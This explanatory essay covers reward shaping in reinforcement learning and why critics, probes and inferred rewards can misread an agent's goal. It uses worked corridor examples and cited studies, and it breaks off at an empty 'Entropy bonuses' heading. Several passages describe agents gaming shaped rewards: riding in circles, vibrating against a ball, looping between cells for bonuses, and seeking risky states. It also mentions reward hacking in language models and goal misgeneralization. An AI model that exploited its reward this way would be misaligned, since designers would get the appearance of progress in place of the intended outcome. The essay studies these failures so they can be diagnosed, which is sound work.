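# How reward shaping distorts what value-based interpretability says about an agent's goals

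## Rewards, values and the ways of reading an agent's goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot body or a conversation, and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. In many tasks the reward that matters is rare. In a maze, for example, the agent may be rewarded only at the exit, which it may almost never reach if it starts out moving at random. Designers therefore often use reward shaping, which adds terms to the reward to make learning faster, such as a small reward for getting closer to the exit. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe reward shaping as a common approach but object that the extra terms tend to include the designer's ideas about how to do the task,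 when a reward should motivate the outcome.

Shaping also makes it harder to work out what an agent is trying to achieve. Many agents learn a value function during training, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. Shaping rewards can change these estimates, so high values can be a misleading guide to the agent's goal.

Suppose two agents learn to walk down the same hallway to an exit. One gets its whole reward at the exit. The other gets its reward in instalments as it makes progress, and loses those instalments if it turns back. Both walk straight to the exit, so an observer couldn't tell them apart, but their value functions rank the same places in opposite order. The first agent's value rises with every step because the reward gets nearer. The second agent's value falls with every step because less reward remains to be collected, and it can be zero right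 in front of the exit. Someone who read the second agent's value function as a map of its goal would conclude that it is heading for the worst place in the hallway.

The instalment agent does what its designer wants, and the only error is in how its goal is read. Added rewards can also change what an agent does, so that it stays in the hallway collecting them and never leaves. High values in the hallway then accurately show what the agent pursues, and the fault lies in the reward. The values can look much the same whether a good goal is being misread or a bad one is being read correctly.

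### Values in a four-cell corridor

Researchers usually describe such tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define an MDP by six items: the possible states of the environment, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probability of starting in each state, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. R gives the reward for taking action a in state s and landing in s′. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action.

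A corridor of four cells, A, B, C and G, is small enough to work out by hand. In each cell the agent can go left, go right or stay, and every move succeeds, except that going left in A leaves the agent in A. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. All other moves give 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy is the agent's way of acting: for each state, a probability for each action. The return is the discounted total of the rewards in one run:

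return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An agent that walks straight from A to G collects 0, then 0, then 1, so its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage A(s, a), which has nothing to do with cell A, is the difference between them. With E for the average over chance outcomes:

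V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s]

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An optimal policy has the highest expected return. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to always go right, which gives the values V(A) = 0.81, V(B) = 0.9 and V(C) = 1.

| Cell | V | Q: left | Q: stay | Q: right | Advantage: left | Advantage: stay | Advantage: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
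| A | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.81 | −0.081 | −0.081 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | −0.171 | −0.09 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.19 | −0.1 | 0 |

G is not in the table because the run ends there. No reward is left to collect, so V(G) = 0. The goal cell therefore has the lowest value in the corridor, while C has the highest, even though an agent could stay in C forever without earning any reward. Value is a forecast of reward. Treating C as rewarding in itself because reward tends to follow from it confuses the two, which is easy to do even without shaping.

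The forecast also depends on the policy. With the same reward, an agent that picks among left, stay and right with equal probability has values of about 0.31, 0.41 and 0.65 in A, B and C, while an agent that never moves has a value of 0 everywhere. So a change in an agent's value estimates between two points in training may come from a change in its behaviour alone.

Many agents have separate parts for acting and for estimating. The actor chooses the actions; it holds the policy. The critic estimates V during training, and the actor's updates depend on whether things went better or worse than the critic's estimate. The measure of "better or worse" is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

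δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic's estimates all start at 0. The first time the agent steps from C into G, δ is 1, and the critic raises its estimate for C. The next step from B to C then also has a positive error, even though it gives no reward, because C now has value, and so the estimates spread backwards from the exit. Once they are correct, every step to the right has an error of 0, and staying in C has an error of 0 + 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which equals the advantage of staying.

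After training, the actor can usually run without the critic. The critic forecasts whatever reward the agent received during training, including any shaping reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) discusses an extreme case, in which the optimal advantage function serves as the reward. In the corridor, the agent would then get 0 for each step to the right and a small penalty for anything else. The optimal policies stay the same, so the agent would still walk to G, but the optimal value of every cell would be 0, so nobody could locate G from a critic that had learned these values.

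### Three meanings of "goal"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "goal", which can mean the designer's aim, the reward used in training, or whatever the finished agent does.

The intended objective is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, written as a reward function without training aids. In the corridor, it gives a reward of 1 for entering G. The training reward is what the agent receives in training, including every shaping term and bonus. The two can differ for more than one reason. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates them. Shaping makes the training reward differ from the intended objective even when the designer could specify the preferences exactly. The corridor's intended objective is easy to write down, but a designer might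 still train on something else because a reward at the far end is slow to learn from.

The behavioural objective is the reward function that best explains what the trained agent does, including in situations unlike its training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define it informally as the objective a system appears to optimise, and more formally as the objective that a perfect method for inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. In their example, an agent in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then fit the training behaviour equally well. They predict different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, so the definition has to cover unfamiliar situations.

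Hubinger and colleagues point out a weakness in the notion of a behavioural objective, which is that everything has one. Even a bottle cap "optimises" for behaving like a bottle cap. They distinguish the behavioural objective from the mesa-objective, the criterion that a system uses if it searches through options internally. A match between behaviour and some reward function does not prove that such a search takes place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) addresses the bottle-cap problem with a stricter definition. It counts behaviour as goal-directed only if the agent's path through the environment is more probable under a mixture of reward-pursuing agents than under a mixture of "devices", policies that nobody has optimised for anything.

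Langosco and colleagues also use the terms "intended objective" and "behavioural objective", but they treat the intended objective as the same thing as the reward that trains the agent. That works when there are no training aids. When shaping is added, the training reward needs its own name, because a reading of the agent's goal can be right about that reward but wrong about the intended and behavioural objectives.

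The instalment agent is an example. Its critic forecasts the training reward accurately, but the intended and behavioural objectives are both "get to the exit", and someone who looks for high values will miss both. Suppose the corridor's designer now adds 0.2 for every step on which the agent stays in B, hoping to get an agent early in training at least halfway. Staying there for ever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, while walking out is worth 0.9, so an agent that learns this reward well stays in B. A critic that peaks at B is then right about the training reward and fairly reflects the behaviour. It is wrong only if someone presents it as the intended objective. In the red-door maze, a problem arises even without shaping. The training reward there is the intended objective, but knowing it perfectly would still not tell us where the agent goes when the doors are blue.

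### Critics, probes and inferred rewards

A readout is any quantity that someone takes from an agent and interprets as evidence of its goal. The most direct one is the critic's output, a single number computed from a state or the agent's observation of it. In an agent that plays a video game, one network often takes in the screen image and outputs both the action probabilities and this value estimate. The estimates alone reveal little about why they are high or low, so researchers add attribution, a family of methods that divide an output among the things that contributed to it. For a given observation, attribution on a critic scores each part of the image, or each feature in a hidden layer, by how much it raised or lowered the estimate. These scores explain the critic's estimate, so if the critic predicts a shaped reward, they reflect that shaped reward too, even though they look a lot like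 a picture of the agent's likes and dislikes.

When no critic is available, as is usual with released language models, researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's hidden activations (the numbers inside it as it processes something). *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses a two-layer network as a value probe. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the probe takes the language model's activations at one layer and predicts the reward, which is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training reduces the TD errors by pushing each prediction toward the discounted next one, and the last prediction toward the actual reward.

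Xu and colleagues also train a probe to predict the TD errors themselves. They split an answer into paragraphs, have the model complete the answer several times from each break, and use the change in success rate from one break to the next, with discounting, as the target.

In both cases the experimenters chose the reward. The probe is trained to predict correctness from the language model's activations, and a good prediction is evidence that the activations contain information about likely success. Good predictions don't show whether the model pursues success, because the same method would work for a different reward if the activations also carried information about it.

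Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) studies an agent's behaviour without examining its internals. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) states the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. IRL takes a record of the agent's actions and an assumption about how they depend on reward, and produces a reward function or a range of them. The simplest assumption is that the agent behaves optimally. A softer one, which Skalse and colleagues call Boltzmann-rational, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its optimal advantage), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 10, an agent in cell C would go right about 66% of the time, stay 24% and go left 10%. IRL works backwards from such frequencies to the advantages, then to rewards that could have produced them.

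For language models, the behaviour is text. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) collect pairs of completions to the same prompt, one from a model trained to be less toxic and one from the model before that training. They turn each completion into a list of numerical features and look for weights on those features that give the trained model's completion the higher reward. Many sets of weights meet this condition, so their method returns a probability distribution over reward functions, and a wide distribution indicates that the text leaves the reward function uncertain. They trained the less toxic model themselves, with a toxicity classifier as the source of reward, so they can check their results against a known training reward. *IR³* (2026) also uses IRL to audit a model after training. It reconstructs the objective that a model has learned from human feedback as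 a separate reward network, then searches that network for features behind reward hacking, in which a model gets high reward without producing the result the designer wanted.

Of these readouts, IRL is by design the closest to the behavioural objective, but its results are ambiguous. Skalse and colleagues show that several reward functions can fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. They study this problem through invariances, which are changes to the reward that leave a given readout unchanged. Adding shaping rewards like the hallway agent's can be such a change. An IRL method given only the walk to the exit may return a reward function with or without the shaping rewards, and more observations of the same walk will not decide between the two.

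## What potential-based shaping changes and what it leaves alone

The instalment agent in the hallway loses its instalments when it turns back, which keeps it heading for the exit. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) turned this idea into a theorem. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) shows what goes wrong without this deduction. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward and a move back then give a total reward of 3 − 2 = 1, so shuttling back and forth forever beats reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move away removes this gain.

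### The theorem and its converse

A potential function Φ assigns a number to each state. Potential-based shaping adds the discounted change in that number to the reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that a policy is optimal under R′ exactly when it is optimal under R, whatever Φ is and however the environment behaves. To prove it, add up the discounted shaping terms over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

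[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses the same amount when it leaves. Every state in between cancels in this way, and only the two ends of the run survive. If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the last term shrinks to nothing. If the run does end, the designer has to set Φ to 0 at the final state. Either way:

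shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore doesn't change, and a policy that was 0.1 short of the best is still 0.1 short. Some steps in a loop may have a positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward by going round the loop.

Conversely, Ng and colleagues show that a non-potential term makes the optimal policy worse in some environment, though not in every one, so the designer must know more about the environment to rule this out. In the corridor, the bonus of 0.2 for staying in B kept the agent there forever. With a bonus of 0.05, staying forever is worth only 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5, against 0.9 for walking out, so the agent leaves. This bonus is safe here even though no potential can produce a bonus for staying in B and nothing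 anywhere else. If the door from C to G opened on only one try in ten, however, walking out from B would be worth about 0.47, and the same bonus would trap the agent.

Whether terms other than potentials are safe depends on how much the designer knows. The original converse assumes the designer knows nothing, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove that potentials remain the only safe choice under much weaker conditions. For example, a designer may know that the environment is a grid without teleportation and be unsure only about the walls and the noise. Their proof requires "distinguishing actions", which means that wherever two next states are possible, there must be different actions that could lead to each. It also requires the term to be safe under every task reward. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in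 *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that when the environment and its reward are fixed, safe terms outside the potential form exist in any non-trivial environment.

### Values move and advantages stay

The proof also gives the new value function. Start the sum at any state s and average over the runs that a policy produces from there:

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

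A′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − V′(s) = A(s, a)

Klassen notes that the shifts in V and Q hold for every policy, not only for optimal ones. Once the critic has learned the shifted values, the TD error does not change either:

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = δ

Potential-based shaping therefore leaves an optimal policy, its advantages and its TD errors unchanged, but subtracts Φ from its values. This makes critics harder to interpret, because designers give high potentials to promising states, and those states' values fall most. They fall because the agent has already received the shaping reward for reaching those states.

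The table below shows how much shaping can change the values in the corridor. Each row uses a different potential, with Φ(G) = 0 and γ = 0.9 throughout. V stands for the original values 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

| Potential | Φ in A, B, C | Critic's values in A, B, C | Reward for stepping into G | Loss from staying once in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Instalments | 0.45, 0.7, 1 | 0.36, 0.2, 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
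| Φ = V | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Φ = 2V | 1.62, 1.8, 2 | −0.81, −0.9, −1 | −1 | 0.1 |

All four agents walk straight to G. With the instalment potential, the agent earns 0.18 for the step into B, 0.2 for the step into C and nothing for reaching G, so its values fall as it approaches G.

Because every move in this corridor succeeds, setting Φ = V makes the shaped reward equal to the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* covers this case, in which every state's optimal value is 0.

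Doubling the potential reverses the critic's ranking of the cells. The agent now gets a reward of −1 for entering G, and C, the cell beside the exit, has the lowest value in the corridor. Going right from C is still the best action. Staying for one step gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 and leaves the agent in C, which has a value of −1, so Q′(C, stay) = −0.2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.1, compared with −1 for going right. The difference is 0.1, as it was before shaping.

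For any set of values f that is 0 at G, the potential Φ = V − f makes the critic's values equal f. A designer could therefore make the values peak at any cell without changing the optimal policy, and the critic would still accurately predict the training reward. So a high value is no evidence of where the agent is going unless we know Φ.

Advantages avoid this problem but contain less information. They compare actions within a state, and going right has an advantage of 0 in A, B and C, so they show which way the agent goes but not where the exit is. Skalse and colleagues answer the wider question of how far someone can work back from Q-values or behaviour to the reward. They describe all the transformations that preserve optimal policies.

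Other kinds of shaping can change advantages even when they leave the optimal policy unchanged. The optimal agent never collects the 0.05 bonus for staying in B, so the value of B remains 0.9, but the advantage of staying there rises from −0.09 to −0.04. A potential does the opposite, changing values while preserving advantages. An auditor who relies on advantages therefore has to know that the shaping was potential-based, not just that it preserved the optimal policy.

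### Shaping as a starting guess

The theorem compares finished policies. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what a potential does while the agent is still learning. He considers Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step it moves one entry a fraction α of the way toward a target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

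Here the maximum is taken over the actions available in the next state. One learner starts from a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward, while the other starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward.

Given the same experiences, both learners make the same changes to their tables. The first gets γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as part of its reward. The second gets the same two terms from its table, where the entries for s′ are higher by Φ(s′) and those for s are higher by Φ(s). Their errors are equal on the first update, so they change their tables by the same amount, and the same is true of every later update. The tables therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that depends only on differences between Q-values in a state will give both learners the same action probabilities. Such rules include greedy choice, greedy choice with occasional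 random actions, and softmax, which is Boltzmann-rational choice applied to the current estimates.

So the two learners behave identically throughout, but their tables differ. In states that both have visited many times, the shaped table settles at Q − Φ and the other at Q. In states that neither has visited, the shaped table still holds Q₀ and the other holds Q₀ + Φ. The potential therefore enters the shaped table only where the agent has experience, and a map of that table's values can show a sudden edge that reflects nothing but where the agent has been.

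The equivalence also explains why a potential that cannot change the best policy can still ruin training. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose Q-values start too low may need exponentially long to find a goal, while one whose Q-values start too high needs only polynomial time in a deterministic environment. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) tested the effect of initial Q-values with the ideal potential, Φ = V for the optimal policy, on an agent crossing a 25-by-25 grid from corner to corner. When all Q-values started at 1 or all started at −1, the agent failed to converge within 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took longer to settle, and starting 0.01 away from 0 fixed that delay.

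Most current agents use neural networks instead of tables, which makes the equivalence less certain. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against assuming it for nonlinear function approximation or for policies that depend on absolute values. A network's initial outputs come from random weights, so one cannot simply set them to Φ. All states also share those weights, so an update for one state shifts the estimates for others. Müller and Kudenko make the same point about states the agent has never visited, whose estimates may have drifted by the time it reaches them. The equivalence argument holds for a network only if the potential is added outside it as a fixed offset, so that the unshaped learner's estimate is the network's output plus Φ(s).

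Their experiments with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, shift the potential of every non-terminal state by b / (γ − 1), which adds b to the reward for every step except the last. In theory, this does not change the optimal policy. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock itself out of a valley and each step gives a reward of −1, only b = 0 and b = 1 produced agents that reliably solved the task, and b = 1 worked best. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 per step for keeping a pole upright, any b above 0 left performance near zero.

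With γ = 0.99 and b = 1, the successful shift raises the correct value of every non-terminal state by 100. Ignoring the part of the potential that depends on the car's speed, the reward changes from −1 on every step to 0 on each step before arrival and 99 on arrival. All the agent's values change from negative to positive. Someone reading the critic might describe the car as escaping a penalty before the shift and pursuing a prize after it, even though the optimal policy is the same.

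### How the guarantee breaks

If the potential is nonzero at the end of a run, shaping leaves a term in the return, γᵀΦ(s_T), that nothing cancels. This term depends on where the agent finishes, so it can change which final state the agent prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. After shaping, the rewards for entering them are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the wrong one whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Shaping can also change the agent's behavior when there is only one final state, because the agent may avoid reaching it. If G in the corridor has a potential of −2 and the other cells have 0, the shaped reward for entering G is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the agent does better by never entering it.

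Grześ therefore sets the potential to 0 in whatever state a run stops, including runs that a time limit cuts off. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue through it. This corrects the totals but can create strange incentives during training. Müller and Kudenko trained agents in a grid world with a reward of −1 per step, a limit of 250 steps and a large negative potential. Resetting that potential to 0 at the time limit gave the agent a large reward in whichever cell it occupied. Some agents then learned the route very quickly, while others got stuck returning to a cell where an earlier run had timed out.

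The shaping term must also use the agent's own discount factor. Designers often reward plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), such as the reduction in distance to a target. For an agent that discounts, this is a different reward:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracket is potential-based and harmless. The remainder rewards the agent at every step for being in a high-potential state. With Φ = 2V in the corridor, plain progress gives the agent 0.18 for stepping into B, 0.2 for stepping into C, 0 for staying there and 1 − 2 = −1 for leaving. The best policy is now to walk to C and stay there.

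This agent's critic has values of 0.36, 0.2 and 0 in A, B and C, the same as those of the instalment agent in the table, which does leave. A low value at C can therefore come from a sound policy that has collected its reward early or from one that never reaches the exit. Because the two critics agree in every cell, no method that uses only their state values can tell whether an agent has the wrong goal or has the right goal and is being misread. The Q-values would distinguish the two agents, since leaving C is the best action for the instalment agent and the worst for this one.

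Potentials that depend on the action also break the cancellation. If the shaping uses Φ(s, a), the shaped Q-value becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the amount subtracted can differ between actions in the same state. For example, if staying in C has a potential of −0.5 and every other action has a potential of 0, then for the policy that always goes right, the Q-value of staying rises from 0.9 to 1.4, above the 1 for leaving. Forbes and colleagues note that such a potential must be removed from the final Q-values to guarantee the original policy. An advantage computed before that correction also contains Φ.

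Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to convert any reward that depends on the current state and action into a potential over states, actions and time, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy. A claim that shaping is "potential-based" is therefore worth checking against the reward code.

Finally, the guarantee concerns optimal policies, and training may stop before the agent has one. Suppose B has a potential of 5 and the other cells have 0. Wiewiora's equivalence implies that a shaped Q-learner that starts from zeros behaves like an unshaped one whose table starts with 5 in every entry for B. Even if each update replaces the old estimate entirely, one try at staying in B lowers the estimate for staying by at most 10%, so the estimate takes at least 17 tries to fall below 0.9, the true value of walking out. If training stops sooner,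 Φ still affects the agent's behaviour and its Q-value differences.

### Potentials that change during training

Many recent methods revise the potential as the agent learns. This can be safe for the same reason that a fixed potential is safe. Bahrpeyma sets out the result, which Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012. Let Φ_k be the potential at step k, and use the new version for the state the agent enters:

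F_k = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

The agent enters s′ at potential Φ_{k+1}(s′) and leaves it on the next step at the same potential, so the terms still cancel except at the start and end of the run. If a designer uses Φ_k for both states, each revision of the potential makes the amount added when the agent enters a state differ from the amount subtracted when it leaves, and the agent may be able to exploit the difference.

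Bahrpeyma stresses that when the potential Φ depends on more than state and time, the guarantee applies to a larger decision problem whose states include everything Φ depends on. If Φ comes from the agent's own value estimates, those states include the learner's parameters, and invariance in the original environment does not follow. Even when Φ depends only on state and time, the critic is harder to interpret. Its correct value at step k is V(s) − Φ_k(s), so it can change between two checkpoints because someone revised Φ, with no change in the task or the policy.

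The timing is harder to get right when agents keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, as they often do. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a vision language model to judge which of two images of the environment is closer to the goal. They train a potential on those judgements, scale it to lie between 0 and 0.9, and set it to 0 in terminal states. During training, they collect new judgements, retrain the potential and recompute the shaping rewards in the buffer. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, so a state just before it has a true value near 1, but if the potential there is near its maximum, the shaped value is only about 0.1.

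They cite the 2012 theorem to argue that the optimal policies survive these revisions. Bahrpeyma disputes that the theorem settles the question, because there are two ways to recompute a stored reward. Suppose the corridor agent stored a step in which it stayed in C while Φ(C) was 1, and Φ(C) later rises to 2. If the program updates only the arrival term, the reward for that step becomes 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and staying forever seems to be worth 8. Leaving gives 0, because the program still subtracts the old Φ(C) of 1, so the agent learns to stay. If the program updates both terms, staying gives −0.2 per step, which totals −2 if the agent stays forever. Leaving gives −1, so it is again the better choice.

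Müller and Kudenko's published algorithm recomputes the shaping rewards with the updated model, which suggests that both terms change together. If so, each version of the buffer is an ordinary, safe shaping problem. But the agent may not finish one problem before the next begins, so their argument from the 2012 theorem still has a gap.

A critic that learns by bootstrapping, meaning that it uses its own estimates as part of its training targets, adds a delay. Suppose the critic has correctly learned V − Φ_old when the potential changes to Φ_new, and write D for Φ_new − Φ_old. Until the critic catches up, its TD errors are:

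δ′ = δ + γD(s′) − D(s)

The extra part is a shaping term based on the change in potential. For a while, it pushes the actor toward states whose potential has just risen, and it also appears in any TD errors measured during that period. Φ therefore leaves TD errors and advantages unaffected only once the critic has settled. Bahrpeyma notes that the invariance theorems do not cover how function approximation, bootstrapping and replay behave when the reward keeps changing.

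Bahrpeyma also names reward normalisation as a case where practice often departs from the guarantees. Dividing the whole reward by a fixed constant c is harmless and gives values of (V − Φ) / c. If c is a running estimate, the shaping reward may add a potential divided by one value of c and later subtract it divided by another, so the two terms don't cancel exactly until the estimate settles.

Subtracting an average reward can do more damage. Müller and Kudenko note in their 2025 paper that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to using a constant potential. The potential would have to be 0 when a run ends, but it isn't, so the shift can change the optimal policy. If the average reward early in training is −0.2, subtracting it adds 0.2 to every step. In the corridor, staying inside forever then gives a return of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, while leaving from C gives 1.2. A trained critic would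 correctly assign a value of 2 to every cell, because the agent now gets a higher return by staying.

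## Bonuses and dense proxies that change the objective

Without discounting, shaping rewards that are potential differences add up to zero around any loop, because the agent loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, presents this as the condition that prevents an agent from profiting by going in circles. Conversely, if a term adds up to zero around every loop and the agent can always get back to where it started, the term is a potential difference. Any two routes from the start to the same place must have the same total, because the same way back cancels both, and that total can serve as the place's potential. So a term that is not a potential difference has a nonzero total around some loop, and if that total is positive, the agent can collect it on every lap.

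*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, the paper reports that the agent was first rewarded for driving toward the goal but not punished for driving away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Parr describes a robot soccer player that is rewarded for reaching the ball. It "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

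### One bonus, three outcomes

Suppose the corridor's designer adds a bonus b each time the agent enters C from B, and takes nothing away when it returns. An agent that walks straight out collects the bonus once, so V(B) = 0.9 + b, while V(C) is still 1. An agent that shuttles between B and C collects it on every second step:

V(B) = b + 0.81b + 0.81²b + … = b / 0.19

In C, leaving is worth 1. Going back to B and then walking out is worth 0.9 × (0.9 + b), which exceeds 1 when b is above 0.19 / 0.9, or about 0.211. Above that threshold, another lap is worth more than leaving every time the agent reaches C, so it never leaves.

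| Bonus b | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Leaving from C | Turning back in C | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | Walks to G |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Walks to G |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | Walks to G |
| 0.3 | 1.42 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 1 | 1.42 | Loops between B and C |

With a bonus of 0.1, the critic's values for B and C are equal. With 0.2, the values peak at B, but the agent still walks through B to the exit exactly as it did before, so it would be wrong to conclude that its goal is to get to B. With 0.3, the values still peak at B, but the agent now spends its time going back and forth next to that peak. That conclusion is then roughly right, and the designer has a problem that a better reading method can't fix. Because the peak is in the same cell in both cases, telling them apart requires watching the agent or comparing the Q-values in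 C.

Forbes and colleagues' condition for bonuses in the harmless range is that they must not change which actions are optimal. A bonus of 0.2 barely meets it. Turning back in C lowers the agent's return by 0.19 without the bonus and by 0.01 with it, so a small error in the critic is enough to make the agent go round again.

As the converse of the invariance theorem implies, the harmless range also depends on the task. For a general discount factor the threshold is (1 − γ²) / γ, which falls to about 0.02 at γ = 0.99. It also falls if the exit is further away. With one more cell between C and G, leaving from C is worth 0.9 and shuttling forever at b = 0.2 is worth about 0.95, so an agent that learns this longer corridor well will loop. The peak at B is misleading about where the agent goes in the short corridor, but it is harder to dismiss because the same reward would keep the agent inside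 the longer one.

### Novelty and prediction error

Exploration bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states or for seeing things it predicts badly. The bonus for the same step usually changes during training because, as *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) explains, it depends on parameters that define what counts as novel. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy, and recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands how its surroundings work.

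A bonus eventually disappears from the critic's estimates if it fades completely and the agent keeps visiting every state, but agents stop visiting some states. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, note that the bonus for reaching new areas persists in the estimate of Q, so agents explore too much and may get stuck oscillating between neighbouring states. They propose learning separate values for the task and for exploration.

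Suppose an agent in the corridor has learned with b = 0.3, so its estimate for turning back in C is 1.42, and the bonus is then removed. Assume that its estimates for B have already recovered, so the correct value of turning back is 0.81 again, and that each try closes a tenth of the gap. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will turn back 12 times before the estimate drops below 1, its estimate for leaving. From then on it always leaves, so the estimate for turning back stays at about 0.98. The agent now behaves correctly, but its Q-value for turning back is still almost as high as its Q-value for leaving.

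Some bonuses are meant to persist. A global bonus compares a state with everything the agent has seen, whereas an episodic bonus starts afresh in each episode. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tracked one of each in the same agent. The global bonus started high and dropped quickly, then more slowly. The episodic bonus rose as the agent learned to collect it, and fell when the agent started to find the task reward. It fell because the agent's behaviour changed, so the agent could still collect it by exploring again.

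*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports that, in discrete navigation tasks, one popular episodic bonus comes close to counting visits to each position within a run. A simple version in the corridor would pay 0.1 for the first visit to B and to C in each run. The agent can't gain anything by looping, so it walks straight to G. On that walk, the values in A, B and C are all 1, however long training lasts, so they no longer rise toward the exit even though the agent takes the same steps as it would without the bonus.

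Prediction-error bonuses can also persist by accident. A television that flips channels at random stays unpredictable, so an agent with such a bonus may sit and watch it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. If a television in A earned the agent 0.15 per step, watching forever would be worth 1.5, and the agent would turn back even from C, right beside the exit. The critic's values would peak at A, accurately reflecting the changed goal. Forbes and colleagues mention a version of this in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents with a popular novelty bonus seek out risky situations, a habit called "dancing with skulls". They also found that earlier methods for making such bonuses safe, including fading them out on a schedule, did no better in that game than the plain bonus, which gives designers some reason to leave a risky bonus in place.

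### Entropy bonuses

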